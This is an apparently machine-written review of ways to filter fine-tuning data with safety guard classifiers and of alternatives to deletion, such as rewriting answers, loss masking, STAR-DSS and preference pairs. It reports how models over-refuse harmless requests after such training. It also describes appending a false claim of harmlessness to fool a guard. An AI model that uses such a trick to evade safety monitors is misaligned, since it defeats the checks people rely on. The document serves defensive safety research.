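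Older work on detoxification also links classifier bias to worse models. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found that detoxified models became worse at predicting text in general, and especially text in African American English or with words such as "gay" and "Muslim". The paper attributes this to toxicity datasets in which such text is often labeled toxic. It compares models before and after detoxification, so it doesn't show how much harm comes from deleting fine-tuning examples.

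*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) removed text with high toxicity scores from pretraining data. With the strictest filter, a 1.4-billion-parameter model's loss on Wikipedia text rose from 2.87 to 3.14, meaning it predicted ordinary text less well. A fine-tuning filter should have a much smaller effect.

### How to audit a filter

Before training, a developer can check whether filtering removed a large share of the examples on any subject. The developer first labels every example by subject, and by language or dialect if possible, using something other than the guard. The guard's harm categories aren't enough, because many guards assign them only to examples they flag. The developer can then calculate each subject's retention rate, which is the number of examples kept divided by the number before filtering.

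Some subjects contain more harmful examples than others, so low retention doesn't prove that the filter made a mistake, and people need to read what it removed. The guard in the invented dataset removes 3,870 examples, 900 of them unsafe. At a minute each, one person could read them all in about 65 hours. It is faster to read 100 removed examples from each subject with low retention. If 80 of the 100 are harmless, the true share of harmless examples among those removed from that subject is probably between 72% and 88%.

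At least two people who know the subject or dialect well should judge each example. It also helps to read some of the examples the guard kept, because the Taiwanese results show that a guard can have few false positives and still miss a lot of harmful content.

Reviewing only the examples where the guard was unsure can save time, but it won't catch confident mistakes. Hu found that removing the least certain half of Gemma's decisions cut its error rate on the rest from 17.3% to 8.4%. On harmless items, however, the average gap between Llama 3.1's confidence and its accuracy was 73 percentage points.

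To find out whether the deletions affect the model, the developer has to train several versions and compare them. The last column uses the invented numbers.

| Training data | Examples removed | Harmless sexual-health examples lost |
|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | None | 0 |
| Filtered | 3,870 that the guard flagged | 800 |
| Random deletion | 3,870 chosen at random | About 77 |
| Corrected | 900 that the guard flagged and reviewers judged unsafe | 0 |

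Comparing the filtered version with random deletion shows whether it matters which examples the guard removed, not just how many. The guard removed both harmful and harmless examples, so this comparison combines the benefits and drawbacks of filtering. The corrected version makes it possible to separate them, because it differs from the filtered version only in the 2,970 harmless examples that reviewers restored. To keep the two the same size, the developer could remove 2,970 ordinary examples, such as recipes, from the corrected version. Each version needs several training runs because the differences may be small.

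The developer should then run the same over-refusal tests on every version and measure the results separately for each subject, because an average refusal rate can hide a problem with one subject, just as an average false-positive rate can. Standard tests such as XSTest are a reasonable start, but the most relevant prompts are the harmless ones that the guard wrongly flagged. The developer can set aside a few hundred of these before training and keep them out of every version's training data.

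People should grade the answers for usefulness as well as refusal, because searching for typical refusal phrases, as Lu and colleagues did, would count a vague, unhelpful answer as a success. The tests should include both harmful and harmless requests on the same subjects. Refusals of the two tend to rise together, so a filter that made the model avoid sexual health altogether could look like a safety improvement if the developer tested only harmful requests.

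If the audit finds that the guard removed many harmless examples on a subject, the developer can restore them, rewrite the guard's policy or retrain the guard. Retraining may not take much data. Chu and colleagues fine-tuned one version of Llama Guard 3 on 1,078 labelled Taiwanese prompts. On their test set, the fine-tuned model flagged 97.7% of the unsafe prompts and 1.7% of the safe ones.

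## Rewriting, masking or pairing flagged examples instead of deleting them

A developer can keep the prompt from a flagged example, instead of deleting the whole example, by replacing the answer, training on only the harmless parts of the original answer, or using that answer as an example of what not to say.

### Replacing the unsafe answer

Fang and colleagues compared deletion with revision in GR-SAP, a method that protects a model's safety during fine-tuning by mixing in safety examples the model wrote itself. They tell the model that it once refused a request on some subject, such as theft or self-harm, and have it repeat the request. They do this 512 times for each of 38 subjects, remove near-duplicates and off-topic requests, and have the model answer the rest. WildGuard then labels the answers.

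Deletion removed every flagged answer along with its request. Revision repeated the request with the words "The above request is harmful. Please refuse it." and replaced the unsafe answer with the resulting refusal. ThinkSafe uses nearly the same instruction, but applies it to every harmful prompt before the model has answered.

They then fine-tuned two models on five ordinary tasks, including mathematics and medical exam questions, with safety examples making up 10% of the data. The table shows harmful-response rates averaged over the tasks and four safety tests.

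| Safety examples added | Llama 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28% | 0.95% |
| All, including those with unsafe answers | 5.99% | 0.57% |
| Flagged examples deleted | 4.99% | 0.55% |
| Flagged examples revised | 0.58% | 0.50% |

Deletion lowered Llama 3's rate by one point, about as much as the results varied between runs. Revision lowered it by more than five points, to well below the model's 3.73% before any fine-tuning. Average accuracy on the five tasks was 64.8% with deletion and 64.6% with revision. OLMo 2 was already so safe that neither treatment could improve it much.

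Fang and colleagues attribute this to the flagged requests being the hard cases. A model learns little from another example of refusing something it already refuses, but a request it wrongly accepts shows where its safety training is weak. Deleting the flagged requests leaves the easy ones, much as SafeChain's all-five rule does.

However, the two versions differ in their mix of requests as well as their answers. Unsafe answers typically make up less than 10% of what the model generates, so revised examples would normally be a small part of the safety data, but Fang and colleagues drew hard and easy cases in equal numbers whenever they had enough hard ones. With school mathematics as the task, the mixture contained about 717 safety examples, of which up to 358 were revised refusals, while the deletion version had no revised refusals. They didn't test revision without this balancing, so it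 is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the new answers and how much from showing the model so many hard requests.

Another of their results may be a clue. When they raised the share of safety data from 10% towards 30%, Llama 3's harmful-response rate on WildJailbreak rose from 0.86% to 8.07% after the mathematics training. They suggest that too much added data makes the model drift. The hard cases may also have run out. At 30%, an equal balance would need about 1,075 of them, and 19,456 generated requests may not have produced that many unsafe answers after filtering. Most of the extra safety data would then have been easy cases.

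Fang and colleagues used WildGuard both to choose the answers to revise and to grade the fine-tuned models, which could make revision look more effective than it is. They checked WildGuard against Llama Guard 3, but only on the models before fine-tuning. The two guards' averages were similar for three models but quite different for Mistral, at 37% and 24%.

Fang and colleagues also tried public safety data in place of the model's own. They removed every example labelled unsafe from BeaverTails and mixed in the rest, but Llama 3's harmful-response rate rose to 31.6%, five times the rate with no safety data. They attribute the increase to noisy, poorly checked examples.

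### What revision does to the crime novelist

GR-SAP's revision instruction allows only refusals, so it would replace the murder scene that Llama 3 wrote for the crime novelist with a refusal. Deletion would only have left the request out of the training data. Balanced sampling makes this worse because it gives the revised examples a much larger share of that data. If 30% of the flagged requests were as harmless as the novelist's, 15% of the safety examples would teach the model to refuse harmless requests.

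Fang and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal. They tested accuracy on the five tasks and the share of harmful answers to risky requests. A model that refused to discuss murder at all could do well on both, so some of the fall from 4.99% to 0.58% may reflect a loss of helpfulness.

The problem is the fixed instruction, which a developer can easily change. If WildGuard flags the answer but not the prompt, the developer can ask for a safer answer instead of a refusal, such as a murder scene that relies on suspense rather than gore. If it flags the prompt, the developer could choose between several types of response, as NVIDIA does for Nemotron 3 Super. The guard should also check the new answers, a step that Fang and colleagues don't describe.

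### Rewriting web text before pretraining

Revision can also work on raw text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5 and had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite the unsafe ones with an explanation of the danger or the history. In their example, a page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynchings were. Rewriting can lose detail, as the part of the conversation that they print doesn't mention the year or the place.

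These results come from pretraining experiments on models with 1.7 billion parameters. After pretraining, every model received the same kind of instruction tuning, including safety examples, and was then fine-tuned on school mathematics. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after the mathematics fine-tuning.

| Pretraining data | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
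| Only the safest text (score 0) | 43.8% |
| With rewritten versions of text scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| With refusals based on text scored 4 or 5 as well | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons based on the same text as well | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe than no filtering, but adding rewritten text to the filtered data cut successful attacks by 10 points. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model never trained on unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. But each step adds both new data and a new kind of data, so part of the gain could come from more varied text. They found no increase in refusals on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects, although they mention over-refusal as a modest drawback in their introduction.

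Like the other pretraining results, this one may not carry over to filters on fine-tuning data.

### Masking the loss on risky tokens

Replacing a whole answer is wasteful if only one paragraph of it is harmful. Loss masking keeps the example as it is but stops the model from learning to write the harmful tokens. If mⱼ is 0 for a risky token and 1 for any other, training minimises

L = −Σ mⱼ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁).

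Masking leaves the risky tokens out of the training loss, so the model isn't trained to predict them. They stay in the context, so the model can still use them to predict the harmless text that follows. Wang and colleagues used masking in the pretraining experiment described earlier, where it preserved the model's ability to recognise toxic text. Rathi and Radford, also in pretraining, compared masking to replacing the tokens with a placeholder, which hides the material completely but leaves gaps in the text.

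Wang and colleagues also tried masking in fine-tuning, using facts about invented authors as a harmless stand-in for risty text. They trained OLMo 1B on these facts and masked the authors' names. The masked model gave a name in 4.1% of its answers, compared with 34.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. It still learned most of what ordinary fine-tuning taught, answering 20.8% of the questions fully correctly, compared with 28.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.5% without fine-tuning.

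Harmful content is usually harder to pick out than names. Every word in a recipe for a poison may be ordinary, and a developer who masks only the chemical's name still trains the model on the steps.

*Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) gives every token in the dataset a risk score and masks the riskiest share, d. It ranks tokens across the whole dataset, so one example may lose most of its tokens and another none. Like the filters that delete the riskiest fifth of the examples, it masks the same share however clean the data is.

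A harsher alternative to masking is to penalise each risky token by adding −log(1 − p) to the loss, where p is the probability the model gives that token. False positives then do more damage, because the model learns to avoid harmless words instead of just not being trained to produce them. In Wang and colleagues' pretraining experiment, perplexity on harmless Reddit posts was 17.9 with the penalty and 17.1 with masking. They penalised only definitely toxic text, since penalising borderline text made the model slightly worse.

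Deleting a flagged example avoids all the computation needed to train on it, but masking part of it saves almost none. *Flatter Tokens are More Valuable for Speculative Draft Model Training* (2026), a paper on small models that speed up larger ones, explains that the model must still process the full text to predict the unmasked tokens, and that standard software still sends the training signal back through the whole sequence.

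### Weighting the loss by the guard's score

Masking doesn't teach the model what to write in place of the harmful passage. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* addresses this with STAR-DSS, a method that keeps the model close to its original behaviour wherever the answer becomes unsafe.

A guard first reads the prompt with the first five tokens of the answer, then with the first ten, and so on, giving a probability of "safe" each time. Let sₜ be the score for the group of five that contains token t. The loss is

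L = Σₜ [ sₜ · (−log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)) + (1 − sₜ) · λ · KLₜ ],

where KLₜ is the divergence between the trained model's prediction for token t and the original model's, and λ, set to 0.5, controls how strongly the second part counts. When the score is near 1, this is ordinary fine-tuning. When it is near 0, the model hardly learns from the answer and training instead holds it to its original predictions.

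The researchers illustrate the score with an answer to a request for a script to attack a database. The answer begins with a refusal, goes on to offer the script, and ends with another refusal. Llama Guard 3's score rises, drops sharply and rises again. With invented scores, the weights would look like this:

| Part of the answer | Guard's score | Weight on copying the answer | Weight on staying near the original |
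|---|---|---|---|
| Opening refusal | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.025 |
| Offer of the script | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.475 |
| Closing refusal | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The model learns both refusals and almost nothing from the part between them. A filter would have to keep or delete the whole answer.

The score recovers at the end even though the harmful middle is still in the guard's input, which suggests that an answer's last words can affect the verdict. The researchers exploited this by adding a few sentences to every answer in PureBad to claim that it contained no harmful content. Granite Guardian's miss rate rose from 3% to 34%. The table compares the two treatments on AdvBench, where the original Llama 3.2 1B gave safe answers 90.19% of the time.

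| Training data | Guard | Safe answers after deletion | Safe answers after STAR-DSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PureBad | Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 79.23% | 89.42% |
| PureBad | Llama Guard 3 8B | 56.35% | 90.19% |
| PureBad with the misleading ending | Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 14.81% | 84.62% |
| Mathematics with 5% PureBad | Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 55.19% | 95.00% |

STAR-DSS seems to depend much less on the guard's accuracy than filtering does. If a guard gives a harmful answer a safety score of 0.6, a filter with a threshold of 0.5 keeps it and the model trains on it in full. STAR-DSS reduces the weight on copying it to 0.6 and adds some pull towards the original model. It also uses the scores for the early parts of the answer, which a misleading ending can't change.

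The researchers write that the method becomes less safe as the guard misses more harmful examples, but their results don't show this. Llama Guard 3 8B had the highest miss rate of the four guards they tried, and also the highest safety score. This result needs some caution because both of its safety scores match the original model's to two decimal places, which could be a coincidence or a copying mistake. The 1B version, which misses 15% of PureBad, still scored 87.88%.

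The mathematics result is the most useful in practice, and the gap is surprisingly large. A likely reason is that STAR-DSS uses the harmful prompts. The original model would refuse most of them, so keeping the trained model close to the original's predictions on those prompts trains it to refuse while it learns mathematics. Deletion removes this refusal training along with the harmful answers. The mathematics score was no worse with STAR-DSS, at 36.4% against 34.7% with deletion.

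The researchers also prove a limit on the harm that the trained model can do:

harm(trained) ≤ harm(original) + √(2ε) + δ,

where ε is the average divergence between the two models over whole answers and δ is the guard's miss rate on the kind of harmful passage it handles worst. If there is any kind that the guard always misses, δ is 1 and the limit says nothing.

STAR-DSS needs many more guard calls than a filter. Scoring 100 PureBad examples took 0.43 minutes on eight GPUs, so 100,000 similar examples would take about seven hours. Training also needs the original model's predictions for every flagged passage. Because STAR-DSS holds the model to its old behaviour, it can't correct answers that were already bad in the original model, whereas revision can.

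### Pairing a safe answer with an unsafe one

Preference training uses the unsafe answer as a contrast. If y⁺ is the preferred answer to prompt x and y⁻ is the rejected one, DPO minimises

L = −log σ( β [ log (p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)) − log (p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x)) ] ),

where p is the model in training, p₀ is a frozen copy of it from before this stage, and β controls how far the two may separate. The loss falls as the safe answer gains probability relative to the unsafe one.

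The pairs can be generated automatically. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the model write eight answers to each prompt. Llama Guard 3 labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and a reward model scored its quality. They used the highest-scoring safe answer as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring unsafe answer as the rejected one, and discarded prompts whose answers were all safe or all unsafe.

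Suppose five answers pass the safety check, with quality scores of 1, 2, 2, 4 and 6, and three fail, with scores of −1, 3 and 7. The method pairs the 6 with the −1. These answers differ in quality as well as safety, so the model could learn to prefer good writing without learning much about harm. Using the well-written unsafe answer, which scored 7, as the rejected one would probably teach the model more about safety.

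Training on pairs made from plainly harmful prompts can make a model much less helpful. The starting model, a version of Llama 3, gave harmless answers to 47% of AdvBench requests. After DPO on safety pairs alone, that rose to 90%, but its answers to ordinary questions won only 36% of comparisons with the starting model's, where 50% means the two are equally good. Drawing up to 64 answers per prompt didn't solve this. Training for helpfulness and safety one after the other kept the win rate between 34% and 46%.

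Huang and colleagues attribute the lack of safe, helpful replies to the prompts. The best safe reply to a request for help with fraud is a refusal, which can't be very helpful, however many replies are sampled. They therefore merged each harmful request with an unrelated harmless one, so that a user might ask both how to descale a kettle and how to get into a neighbour's email. A good answer helps with the kettle and declines to help with the email. They wrote four versions of each merged prompt and kept the one with the largest gap in quality between its best safe and worst unsafe answers.

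With these prompts and training for both goals at once, the model gave harmless answers 96.5% of the time and won 79.1% of the helpfulness comparisons. The best rival method, which also builds pairs by sampling, reached 94.0% and 70.1%. The merged prompts may account for much of the difference, so the improvement can't be attributed to pairing alone. Llama Guard 3 also graded the finished models for harmlessness, and none of the tests used harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

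Choosing the answers with extreme scores also magnifies the effect of the guard's mistakes. Suppose four of eight answers are unsafe and the guard misses 10% of unsafe answers. The chance that it misses at least one of the four is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Full answers often get higher quality scores than refusals, so a missed unsafe answer may well become the preferred answer. If the guard also wrongly flags 3% of safe answers, there is an 11% chance that it flags at least one of the four safe ones. A short refusal with a low quality score could then become the rejected answer, and DPO would make the model less likely to refuse.

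### Comparing the options

Each of these treatments uses the same guard, but its errors have different effects.

| Treatment | Extra cost | Harmful example the guard misses | Harmless example the guard flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | One guard call per example, and less data to train on | The model trains on it in full | The model loses the example |
| Revision | A new answer for each flagged example | The model trains on it in full | The model may learn to refuse a harmless request |
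| Loss masking | A risk score for every token | The model trains on the tokens that the scores missed | The model doesn't practise writing the masked words |
| STAR-DSS | A guard call for every five tokens, and the original model's predictions | The model learns less from any part with a lowered score | The model learns less and stays near its original behaviour |
| Pairing | Several answers per prompt, a quality score, and preference training | It may become the preferred answer | It may become the rejected answer |

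Revision takes little compute when few examples need it. Generating and revising all the safety data for one model took Fang and colleagues about 13 minutes on a single GPU. For most developers choosing between revision and deletion, the effect of false positives matters more than the compute.

In the invented dataset from the previous section, the guard wrongly flags 800 of 2,000 harmless answers about sexual health. Deleting them leaves 1,200 good answers. Revising them with GR-SAP's instruction keeps those 1,200 but turns the other 800 into refusals. This is clearly worse than deletion, because 40% of the harmless questions on the subject are then paired with refusals in the training data. If the instruction instead asked for a safe and helpful answer, most of the 800 questions would probably get one, and the guard's mistakes would waste little more than the time needed to write the new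 answers.

STAR-DSS does less harm here, as long as the original model already answers such questions well. Loss masking also does less harm, but if the guard flags frank words about sex, the model would get less training in using them.

Revision also produces preference pairs with little extra work, since the developer has both the flagged answer and its replacement. But if the flag was wrong and the replacement is a refusal, preference training teaches the model to prefer the refusal to the good answer.
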